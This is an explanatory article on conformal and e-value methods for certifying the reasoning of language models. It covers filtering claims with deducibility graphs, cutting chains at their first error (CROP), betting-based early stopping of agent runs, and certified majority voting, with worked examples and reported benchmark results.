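A language model first splits the response into claims. A scoring rule gives each claim a confidence score, a program deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off, and the language model joins the remaining claims back into prose. The scoring rule that worked best generates five more responses to the same question and counts how many of them contain the claim.

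To set the cut-off, people label every claim in a calibration set of responses as right or wrong. For each response, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the wrong claims. If a response has wrong claims with scores of 1 and 3 out of 5, its cut-off must be just above 3. With 99 calibration responses and a target error rate of 10%, the program sorts the 99 cut-offs and uses the 90th smallest. The claims that remain in a new response from the same source are all right with probability at least 90% and, if no cut-offs are tied, at most 91%.

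Requiring every remaining claim to be right is a demanding standard. If ten claims were each right 90% of the time, independently, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. But an empty response also meets the standard, because it contains no wrong claims. Filtering claims with poor scores therefore leaves less text but doesn't break the guarantee.

After finding many errors in crowd workers' labels, Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 responses from each of three datasets themselves. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors, and deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the error-free share by about 15 percentage points. The error-free share depended a good deal on which responses were in the calibration set, with a standard deviation of about 9 points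 when each set had only 25 responses.

### Why true claims are not enough

One MATH problem is to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i, so it got 3i instead of i. The filter removed the mistake and kept the other two powers. This works well because each of those powers makes sense without the other.

In most reasoning, some steps depend on earlier ones, so filtering claims separately can remove a step that a later one needs. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The model's solution finds two expressions for the slope, sets them equal to get one unknown, and then makes an arithmetic error on the other unknown. Filtering the claims separately removes the error, but it also removes the second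 expression for the slope while keeping the line that sets "these" equal. Every remaining line is true, but the reader can't see where one of them came from.

Coherent factuality replaces truth with a stricter requirement: each claim yᵢ in a sequence y₁, …, yₙ must be deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. The term "deducible" is deliberately left undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. What counts as accepted knowledge also varies. A solution can normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it. The definition doesn't require relevance, so a well-supported but irrelevant claim is still allowed.

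### Deducibility graphs

To apply this definition, a program needs a record of which claims depend on which. A deducibility graph provides this record, with arrows from premises to the claims that follow from them. A claim's ancestors are all the claims that lead to it, directly or through other claims.

An ideal deducibility graph has an extra starting point that represents the question and all accepted knowledge. Every properly supported claim descends from this starting point, and no faulty claim does. With such a graph, faulty claims could be removed without statistics by keeping only the claims that descend from the starting point, but drawing the graph requires already knowing which claims are right.

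An approximate deducibility graph has no such starting point and doesn't show which claims are faulty. It only has to show enough premises for each claim, and it may show too many. Formally, it must meet two conditions on every set of claims that includes all its own ancestors:

- If some order of the set is coherently factual, then every order that respects the arrows is too.
- If no order of the set is coherently factual, adding more claims never repairs it.

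Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw the graph. They then score each claim's risk with the same count over five extra responses, reversed so that rare claims get high risks. At each threshold, the program selects the claims with risks at or below it and removes any claim with a missing ancestor. An optional refinement averages a claim's risk with the median risk of its descendants, so a claim's risk falls when the claims that build on it have lower risks.

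### A small graph, step by step

Suppose the fraction exercise also asks whether the sum of the numerator and denominator is odd, and a model writes six claims. The risk values in this example are invented.

| Claim | Text | Rests on | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | The question | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | x = 14 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | The denominator is 35 | 3 | 0.20 |
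| 5 | 14 + 35 = 59 | 3 and 4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | The sum is odd | 5 | 0.40 |

Claim 5 is wrong, since the sum is 49. Claim 6 happens to be true. Claim 2 has a higher risk than claim 3 because other solutions reach x = 14 without writing that particular line. Raising the threshold gives these sets:

| Threshold | At or below the threshold | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
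| 0.30 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.40 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.60 | All six | All six |

At 0.20, separate filtering would output x = 14 without any supporting algebra. The ancestor rule holds back claims 3 and 4 until claim 2 passes. At 0.40, it also holds back claim 6, even though the claim is true and a careful reader could deduce it from claims 3 and 4. The graph links claim 6 to claim 5 because the model derived it from claim 5.

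If this solution is in the calibration set, the program records its tolerable risk as 0.60, the threshold at which the kept claims first stop being coherently factual. A solution without errors has an infinite tolerable risk. With 99 calibration solutions and a 10% target, the program takes the tenth smallest tolerable risk as its limit. For a new solution, it uses the highest threshold strictly below the limit. The result can contain an error only if the new solution's tolerable risk is below the limit, which happens with probability 10/100 by the usual ranking argument.

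If this solution is new and the limit is 0.35, the program uses the threshold 0.30 and keeps claims 1 to 4, which are all correct. With a limit of 0.25, the threshold would be 0.20 and the program would keep only claim 1, which restates the question. Lowering the limit slightly can therefore remove most of a correct argument.

The same calibration also works outside reasoning. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) use it in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* to choose sets of decisions that are all safe with a stated probability. They name language-model reasoning as one possible application.

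### What the coverage guarantee assumes

The theorem for coherent factuality guarantees that the kept claims are coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. Like any split conformal guarantee, it is marginal and can fail when the tasks change. It does not require a good graph. A bad graph makes the program consider odd sets of claims, but the limit accounts for this if people judged those same sets during calibration. The matching upper bound, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), does require valid graphs and also assumes that every solution contains an error.

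In practice the graph matters more than this suggests, because of how people label the data. Judging every set of claims is slow, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used a faster method, in which annotators judged whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. A set then counts as coherently factual if it includes all its claims' ancestors and every claim passes this test. If the graph in the example had no arrow from claim 2 to claim 3, claims 1 and 3 would count as coherently factual without claim 2, and the guarantee would cover a property that readers don't want.

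The MATH experiments used the easier-to-collect labels for calibration and human judgments of whole sets to check the results. Both bounds held, which is good evidence that the graphs were adequate for MATH. The experiments on FELM, a benchmark of model responses with labelled claims, used only the easier-to-collect labels, and the results were slightly off target.

They also inspected ten of GPT-4o's graphs, and all met the two conditions. Even if those ten were a random sample, up to 26% of GPT-4o's graphs could be invalid, by the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence. Only four of ten graphs from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, were valid. GPT-4o had trouble with longer solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, since most facts about a person's life don't follow from each other.

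### How much reasoning survives

On MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Filtering claims separately, without the graph, missed the coherent factuality target on MATH and at every level they tried on FELM. A crude graph in which each claim depends on the one before it kept fewer claims on MATH at most targets, but did better on FELM, where the reasoning is more linear. Filtering claims separately and then removing those whose ancestors are missing gives coherent text, but it often overshoots the target and so removes more claims than the target requires.

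Fewer of GPT-4's solutions contained an error when it started from a filtered solution. The error rate was 28% when it received only the question, 17% when it completed a separately filtered solution, and 11% when it completed a coherently filtered one. Both filters used a target error rate of 10%.

The method did much less well in a later test. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) applied it to 202 MATH problems with solutions by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The method kept 3.33 of about 7.3 claims per problem (46%) at the 90% target, and 0.73 claims per problem at the 97% target.

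In this test, 81.2% of the solutions had no errors to begin with. Deleting a random 47% of all solutions and leaving the rest untouched would therefore also have raised the error-free share to 90%, while keeping 53% of the claims. The method did worse than this random deletion on this data. In the original MATH test, the method kept close to 80% of the claims, while random deletion would have kept only about 36%.

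Much of the trouble seems to come from the risk scores. In one problem with a 94% target, all 12 claims were correct, but the method kept none of them. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. GPT-5-mini rarely used them again, so key steps never appeared in the extra responses. In another problem, a false claim appeared in every extra response, and the method kept it and the solution's six other claims, even though the solution made no sense.

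Hittesdorf and colleagues replace the count with a score learned from about 30 features of each claim. Training is difficult because each claim is either kept or deleted, so a small change in the score usually has no effect. They use smooth approximations during training to work out which way to adjust the score, then return to the original method for the final calibration, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the approximations. At the 90% target, the learned scores kept 5.99 claims per problem on MATH, or 82%. On FELM they helped little, raising the share of claims kept from 68.9% to 71.2%, and at targets between 92% and 94% they kept fewer claims than the simple count.

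On FELM, the learned scores still relied mostly on the simple count, but on MATH they relied mostly on a claim's position in the solution and its connections in the graph. Neither of these has much to do with whether the claim is true, and Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not carry over to reasoning that is well organised but wrong. At targets of 98% and above on MATH, the learned method rejected every claim because so few calibration solutions contained errors.

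### Stopping before the error

All of these methods check the reasoning after the model has finished. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead checks it during generation. After each new claim, a program scores the whole graph so far. If the score is within a calibrated limit, the model continues. Otherwise, the program stops the model and returns the last graph that passed.

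The limit depends on whether the user wants to avoid including false claims or omitting correct ones. The no-false target requires that the returned graph contain no false claims, with probability at least 1 − α. For each solution that contains an error, the program scores the graph when the first false claim enters, then sets the limit so that only a fraction α of these scores fall at or below it. The no-miss target requires that the graph contain every correct claim. For this target, the program scores the smallest graph that includes them all and sets the limit high enough to admit a fraction 1 − α of these graphs.

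In the worked example, a no-false rule should stop after claim 4. A no-miss rule must continue to claim 6, which is true, and so must also accept claim 5, which is false. The no-miss target therefore suits a user who can tolerate some errors but doesn't want to lose steps that later reasoning needs.

The score has to grow as the graph grows. Suppose the limit is 0.40 and three successive graphs score 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The program stops at the second graph and never reaches the third. But if the third graph is the first to include every correct claim, calibration treats it as reachable because its score is below the limit, so the no-miss guarantee fails. The no-false guarantee depends less on this condition, because a false claim can be included only if the first graph that contains it passes, and calibration uses that graph's score.

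To make the score grow, Wang and colleagues add a penalty for size:

S(U) = B(U) + λ · (number of claims in U)

Here U is the graph so far and B(U) is a learned estimate of its risk, between 0 and 1. Adding claims can lower B, so to keep the score from falling, λ must be at least as large as the biggest drop per added claim. That maximum can't be computed over all possible problems, so it is estimated from the calibration data. On MATH, violations disappeared once λ was large enough. But a very large λ is no use, because the score then mostly counts claims and the rule becomes stopping after a fixed number of steps.

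Part of their motivation was that the earlier method, coherent factuality, could remove most of an answer. On world-knowledge questions from FELM, it kept only 17% of the claims on average, and for many questions it kept none, which satisfies the guarantee but leaves the user without an explanation. World-knowledge questions may suit the method badly, since facts about the world often don't depend on each other and a mistaken arrow between claims can remove a true one.

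Stopping early also has a major drawback, as these results for a 90% target show. The early-stopping results are for the no-false target, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Source | Data | Method | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | MATH | Deletion, simple count | Close to 80% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | MATH | Deletion, simple count | 46% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | MATH | Deletion, learned scores | 82% |
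| Hittesdorf and colleagues | FELM | Deletion, simple count | 69% |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | FELM | Deletion, learned scores | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH | Early stopping | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues | GSM8K | Early stopping | 27% |
| Wang and colleagues | FELM, world knowledge | Early stopping | 25% |

The rows use different solutions and labels, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But early stopping has an inherent disadvantage because it discards everything after the stopping point, including correct claims unrelated to the risky one. The no-miss target removes too little. At 90%, it removed only 4% to 10% of the claims and left an average of about 0.5 false claims per solution.

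How much must be deleted also depends on the model. If 95% of a model's solutions are already free of errors, a 90% target requires no deletion. For the strongest current models, these methods matter mainly on harder problems or at stricter targets, and stricter targets need more labelled solutions.

### Rewriting a step instead of losing it

A system that detects a risky step can also have the model rewrite it. Wang and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and an 80% target. Rewriting risky steps during generation corrected 43% of the wrong answers and made 16% of the right ones wrong. When calibration was applied only after the full solution, the figures were 12% and 70%. An answer counted as right if it matched a reference answer from "randomized rethinking", a weaker standard than an answer key. The theorem covers stopping, so its guarantee doesn't extend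 to the rewritten solutions.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) makes rewriting central to the method and extends it to scientific text. Its system, Scientific Feasibility Control, checks each claim as the model writes it. Fixed rules test for violations of conservation laws and mismatched units, a neural model assesses whether the claim makes sense, and a third check compares the text with formulas and images. The claim's score is the highest of the three weighted risks. If the score is above the threshold, the system keeps the claims that have passed and has the model generate a different continuation from there.

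On PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% correctly, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. It also produced output that was 91.7% scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4. At a 90% target, the system kept 80% of the claims, while separate filtering kept 65%. An average problem took 53 seconds and about 16 checks.

The improvement in validity is substantial, but it is unclear how much the graph contributes. Without the graph, but with the step-by-step checks and scientific rules, the system did slightly better on PhyX, with 53.1% accuracy and 92.1% validity. Some reported figures also disagree. For example, accuracy on MATH is 48.9% in one table and 47.9% in another. Both are far below the 71.2% that Mo and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model without any of these checks, although DeepSeek-R1's validity was lower, at 86.4% compared with the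 system's 93.2%.

They also prove a coverage guarantee, arguing that building graphs by a fixed procedure leaves the examples exchangeable. This argument holds here only if the calibration solutions come from the same system with the same threshold already in place, because the threshold also decides when the model has to try again, so changing it changes the text. If someone calibrates on ordinary solutions and then switches the rewriting on, the new solutions come from a different process and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

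## How much of a reasoning chain can be kept before the first error?

Solutions that go wrong often begin with several correct steps. A tutor might mark the last correct step and ask the student to continue from there. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a method called Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes (CROP). Unlike coherent factuality, CROP doesn't need a graph of which claims depend on which.

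### Cutting a chain at a threshold

A verifier gives every step of a finished chain a risk score, with higher scores for steps that look more likely to be wrong. CROP keeps steps in order until one scores above a threshold λ, then withholds that step and everything after it.

In the six-claim solution to the fraction exercise, the first error is claim 5, "14 + 35 = 59", so CROP should ideally return claims 1 to 4. With the invented risks from the earlier table, any threshold from 0.30 up to just below 0.60 gives this result. A threshold of 0.25 keeps only claim 1, because claim 2 has a risk of 0.30 and the claims after it are dropped too. For the chain that ends in x = 5, the ideal output is empty because the first line contains a miscopied fraction.

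Propagated errors cause less trouble when a chain is cut at its first error than when a method scores every step. A verifier may give x = 5 a low risk, but this does no harm if it catches the miscopied fraction, because x = 5 is then cut too. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) similarly labels opening runs of steps instead of single steps in its training data for verifiers, because the correctness of a single step after an error is ill-defined. However, if a side remark near the start is wrong, cutting there removes every later step, including those that don't depend on it.

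To choose the threshold, CROP needs a calibration set of chains with labelled errors. A chain is contaminated if its kept steps include a labelled error, and the loss is 1 for a contaminated chain and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only add steps to the end of the kept run, and it never removes an error that is already there. The loss can therefore change from 0 to 1 as λ rises, but never back. CROP uses the highest λ for which

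(1 + number of contaminated calibration chains) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration chains and α = 5%, at most four may be contaminated. With fewer than 19 chains, the left side exceeds 5% even if none are contaminated, so CROP always returns an empty run.

The proof uses the same ranking argument as the one for coherent factuality. A chain's tolerable risk is now the lowest threshold that lets in its first error. Later errors don't affect this value, so annotators can stop at the first one.

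### Why the loss must move in one direction

CROP is a special case of conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works for any loss that is at most some number B and never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. The rule picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. The loss can also be a fraction. In one experiment, it was the share of a polyp's pixels that an image program missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the program missed 9.9% on average.

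Some natural losses don't qualify because they can rise or fall as the threshold increases. One example is the share of kept steps that are wrong. If one of five kept steps is wrong, the share is 20%, but a higher threshold might add a correct sixth step and lower it to 17%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the proof needs losses to move in one direction because this makes the setting chosen without the new example at least as cautious as the one that all n + 1 examples would give. One remedy is to replace each loss with the worst value it takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the rule very conservative.

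### How much CROP keeps

Cheung et al. tested CROP on six collections of chains with labelled errors. They compared five ways of scoring steps, from random numbers to a process reward model combined with other features. These are the results for a 5% target.

| Data | Chains | Kept with random scores | Kept with the best scores | Contaminated with the best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,500 | 62.0% | 97.5% | 4.2% |
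| GSM8K | 1,319 | 27.2% | 81.7% | 5.1% |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | 9.8% | 46.7% | 4.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10,000 | 2.5% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| PRMBench | 5,000 | 8.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| PRM800K | 8,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 4.6% |

The guarantee held up well, since the small excesses over 5% are within the variation between data splits. How much of a chain CROP keeps depends heavily on the data. Only about 8% of the Arithmetic chains contain an error, compared with 96% on PRMBench, so even random scores keep most of the Arithmetic text.

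The PRM800K figure is less impressive because a scorer that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and position kept 89.0%, so formatting largely predicts the labels there. On Arithmetic and GSM8K, the process reward model does improve on the surface scorer. After Cheung and colleagues balanced the data for such features, the model kept 89.5% of the steps, compared with 62.0% for the surface scorer.

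At a 5% target, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps on Arithmetic and 81.6% on GSM8K, while a rule that accepts or rejects whole chains, calibrated to the same target, kept 95.8% and 77.9%. The gains are small, probably because most of these chains have no errors and both methods keep most of those in full. At a stricter 2.5% target on GSM8K, CROP kept slightly less than the whole-chain rule, though the difference was within the noise. CROP also returned fewer complete chains, 83.7% against 86.5% when the process reward model scored both datasets together, so someone who needs finished solutions may prefer the whole-chain rule.

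### Why a verifier that ranks better can certify less

Researchers often measure a verifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, adding other features to the process reward model raised its AUROC from 0.866 to 0.881 but cut the share of steps kept from 81.7% to 63.1%. On ProcessBench, AUROC also rose and the share of steps kept also fell, but by smaller amounts.

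AUROC pools all the steps and ignores their order, but CROP stops at the first score above the threshold. A false alarm on the first step of a ten-step chain therefore discards all ten steps, while one on the last step discards only that step. Cheung and colleagues illustrate this with a three-step chain in which only the last step is wrong. One verifier gives the steps risks of 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step highest, so both have a perfect AUROC. At a threshold of 0.5, however, CROP keeps no steps with the first verifier and both correct steps with the second. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would let CROP keep both correct steps with the first verifier too, but the same threshold has to be used for every chain, and 0.75 would miss an error that scored 0.6 in another chain.

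Some of the reversals may simply be due to the spacing of the available thresholds. On PRMBench, the process reward model had a higher AUROC than the surface scorer but kept only 4.8% of the steps, compared with the scorer's 16.2%. The reward model's contamination rate was 0.6%, far below the permitted 5%. On this benchmark, CROP could choose from only 101 evenly spaced thresholds, which were probably too widely spaced for a model whose scores cluster near zero.

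Ranking accuracy is a reasonable first filter for verifiers. In *AgentProcessBench*, models that labelled individual steps more accurately were usually better at finding the first error, with a correlation of 0.90. But to choose between two good verifiers, a user should calibrate both and compare how much of the reasoning chain each one keeps.

### What the 5% covers

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds only on average, and the contamination rate varied widely with chain length and problem difficulty. In the combined Arithmetic and GSM8K results, the rate was 2.8% for chains of two to five steps but 9.7% for chains of ten or more. On Arithmetic alone, it rose from about 2% for the easier problems to 7.3% for the hardest.

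About 86% of these chains had no errors, so they couldn't be contaminated. Among the chains that did contain an error, CROP kept the error in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on where it occurred. So if a reader has other reasons to think a particular chain contains a mistake, the 5% figure offers very little reassurance about the part CROP kept.

The guarantee also covers only labelled errors. A stronger language model labelled the GSM8K chains, and a similar judge combined with automatic checks labelled the Arithmetic chains. Neither set of labels has a human-audited error rate. If the labelling process overlooks an error in 2% of chains, the true contamination rate could be as high as 7%.

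As with other conformal methods, the guarantee no longer holds when the task changes. When Cheung and colleagues trained and calibrated on Arithmetic and then tested on GSM8K, 14.8% of the kept runs contained an error.

### Giving the kept steps to another model

The kept steps don't answer the question, so a model has to finish the solution. Cheung and colleagues gave four small models each problem alone, with the full original chain, with the chain only if the whole-chain rule accepted it, or with the steps that CROP kept. They used two datasets, and CROP's steps gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight model-dataset pairs, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points over the best alternative. In the other three, CROP's steps did worse than the best alternative by about 1 point.

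The benefit depended on whether the kept steps were free of errors. Among chains that originally had a wrong answer, keeping the steps exactly up to and including the last correct one raised accuracy by 6 points over giving the question alone. When the kept steps included an error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone.

Llama-3.1-8B did worse with CROP's steps than with the best alternative on both datasets, possibly because a model from the same family had written the original chains. In one problem, Becca has 12 more cards than Smendrick, who has 3 × 47. The original chain correctly reached 3(47) + 12 but then gave the result as 147 instead of 153. CROP kept the 14 correct steps and withheld the mistake. Llama repeated the mistake when it continued from those steps, although it answered 153 when given only the question.

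These comparisons probably favour partial solutions a little, because the models had a strict length limit. In all four worked examples that the paper presents as successes for CROP, the model that saw only the question reached the limit before finishing. A partial solution supplies correct reasoning and also leaves the model less to write.

### Betting against a run in progress

CROP works on finished chains. An agent that searches the web or runs code may take many costly steps, so its user may want to stop a failing run early. This requires checking after every step, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

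E-values avoid this problem. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes an e-value as the payout from a $1 bet against a hypothesis. The payout is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, it averages at most $1. A large payout is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a run will end in a correct answer, and a verifier marks each step "good" or "poor". Each step has a 20% chance of being marked poor in a successful run and a 60% chance in a failing one, independently of the other steps. A bet against the hypothesis multiplies the bettor's money by 0.6/0.2 = 3 after a poor step and by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after a good one. If the run is going to succeed, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the verifier marks five steps poor, good, poor, poor and poor, the bettor's money goes from $1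 to $3, $1.50, $4.50, $13.50 and $40.50.

An alarm at $20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however many times the user checks. Choosing when to quit can't make a fair game profitable on average, so a bettor who stops on reaching $20 still ends with an average of at most $1. If the bettor reaches $20 with probability p, that average is at least 20p dollars, so p can't exceed 1/20. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, which is called Ville's inequality.

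The bettor's money must never go negative, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be sure of eventually finishing ahead. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that because the money can't fall below zero, the result needs no restriction on when the bettor stops. The successive bets must also form a single game, in which each bet is fair given everything seen so far. Chugg and colleagues warn that a series of separately valid e-values lacks this protection, since someone could stop at the largest.

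They also point out that a small payout isn't necessarily evidence for the hypothesis. A bet that always returns exactly the stake is valid and never makes money, even when the hypothesis is false. For the same reason, the absence of an alarm doesn't certify that a run will succeed.

### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents and reasoning models. It tests the hypothesis that the final output will be correct. The method limits the false alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that it flags at any point. It does not limit how many failing runs it misses, though a user can control that instead by swapping the null and alternative hypotheses. A run counts as successful if its final output is correct, even if its reasoning contains errors.

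The best bet is the probability of seeing the verifier's scores so far in a failing run, divided by the probability of seeing them in a successful run. In failing runs, the logarithm of this ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other valid bet. Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far. If 60% of all runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 20% chance, the estimated ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

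Because the ratio is only an estimate, an alarm at 1/α no longer has a guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore choose the threshold from calibration data:

1. Split the calibration runs in two, and train the classifiers on one half.
2. For each successful run in the other half, record the highest ratio it reaches at any step.
3. Sort these maxima, and use the binomial distribution to pick one that is high enough to keep the false-alarm rate below α with confidence 1 − δ.

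With α and δ both at 5%, the second half must contain at least 59 successful runs, or the method never raises an alarm. Using each run's maximum score accounts for the repeated checks, and this would work for any score. So in this version the guarantee comes from the calibration, and the betting theory is only used to choose a good score to track.

Even a verifier whose probabilities are accurate on average would need this step. Suppose it gives 99,000 runs a score of 0.005, and 495 of them succeed. It gives another 1,000 runs a score of 0.5, and 500 of them succeed. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a rule that flags every run with a predicted chance of success below 1% would flag 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

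Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets, and its false-alarm rate stayed within the limit on all of them. These results are for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%.

| Rule | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
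| Estimated ratio with a threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught more failing runs than any other rule that stayed within the false-alarm limit. However, the calibrated verifier raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. Its scores were probabilities that a language model wrote as text, and such a model may reuse a few round numbers, which would leave few useful thresholds. Some of E-valuator's advantage may come from spreading the scores out.

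Stopping early gave mixed results. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and kept 86% of the correct answers, only slightly better than skipping a random 16% of the problems. On its best dataset, it used 80% of the tokens and kept 90% of the correct answers, a larger improvement over random skipping.

### Do the bets improve on a simple threshold?

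An independent comparison in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to E-valuator. The paper's method flags a run when the verifier's score first falls below a single calibrated threshold. One version sets the threshold with the same conformal rule as CROP, counting false alarms among successful runs. On MATH, this was competitive with E-valuator and flagged failing runs much earlier, after about half their steps. With the uncalibrated 1/α threshold, E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models.

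The two papers used different verifiers, which may explain much of the disagreement. They also measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failing runs that each method caught, so a method can look slower because it also catches harder cases, but late. The verifier mattered more than the rule. At a 30% false-alarm limit, a process reward model caught over 90% of failing runs, while the generating model's own word probabilities caught about half.

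A verifier can also separate failed responses from successful ones almost perfectly without giving early warning of failures. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a simple rule based on a token cap had an AUROC of 0.999 but gave no early warnings. A classifier that used the model's internal activations had the same AUROC and gave early warning of about 80% of failures.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use bets without calibration data. Their method regularly prompts the model for its current answer and tracks how long it has stayed the same. One series of bets grows when this stability rises above its recent trend, and the method then accepts the current answer. A second series grows when stability falls, and the method then abandons the chain. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the method reached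 57% accuracy with half the usual tokens, compared with 44% for the best method calibrated on 50 examples. Running every chain to the end gave 73% accuracy.

Ville's inequality applies here without calibration because the hypothesis is only that the signal has no upward trend (or, for the second series, no downward one). The guarantee therefore limits how often the method mistakes random movement for a trend, but not how often the accepted answer is wrong, and a model that settles early on a wrong answer produces the same rising signal as one that settles on the right answer.

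## What can be certified when only final answers can be graded?

Checking the steps of a solution takes a lot of expert time. For Hard2Verify, mathematicians spent about two and a half hours on each solution. A program can compare final answers with a key almost instantly, so many certificates, including E-valuator's, use only whether the final answer was right. Some use no grades at all.

None of them covers the steps. Suppose a model solves every exercise of one type like the earlier chain that goes from 5x = 6x + 14 to x = 14, with two sign errors that cancel. A teacher who compares 100 answers with a key finds no mistakes and can again certify an error rate below 3% for the answers, even though every chain is unsound. A second model that reaches the same 100 answers by correct algebra gets the same grades, so no calculation that uses only the grades can tell the two models apart.

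Grades do set a lower limit on the share of unsound chains. If the question and answer key are right, a wrong answer must come from an unsound chain, so a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong has at least 10% unsound chains. Grades set no upper limit, because correct answers can also come from flawed reasoning. For the small models described earlier, 50% to 69% of correct answers did. At those rates, a model with 90% accuracy would reach the right answer by unflawed reasoning only 28% to 45% of the time.

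### Voting as an estimate

Self-consistency samples several reasoning chains for the same question and returns the most common final answer. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) treats that answer as an estimate of the model's mode, the answer the model is most likely to give.

Suppose a model answers the fraction exercise with 14 in 50% of samples, 5 in 30% and 21/4 in 20%. The mode is 14, but a small vote can miss it by chance. For n independent samples, k possible answers and a gap g between the two most likely ones, Hoeffding's inequality gives

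probability that the vote misses the mode ≤ (k − 1) · exp(−ng²/2)

Here k is 3 and g is 0.2, so 185 samples bring the limit just below 5%.

In practice, nobody knows the gap in advance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate decides when to stop sampling, using the same kind of bets as E-valuator:

1. Before each new sample, note the current leader and the runner-up.
2. Place one bet that gains if the new answer is the leader and loses if it is the runner-up. Any other answer leaves the money unchanged.
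3. Place a second bet that gains on the leader and loses on any answer other than those two.
4. Stop and certify the leader when each bet has multiplied its money by 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error probability.

Suppose a gain multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the leader is really no more likely than the runner-up, the first bet can't make money on average, so by Ville's inequality it turns $1 into $20 with probability at most 5%. Eight gains in a row are enough to reach $20. The actual method varies its stakes, and the number of samples it needs is roughly

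2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up. For 50% against 30%, that is about 120 samples at ε = 5%. If the leader had 80% and the runner-up 10%, it would be about 11.

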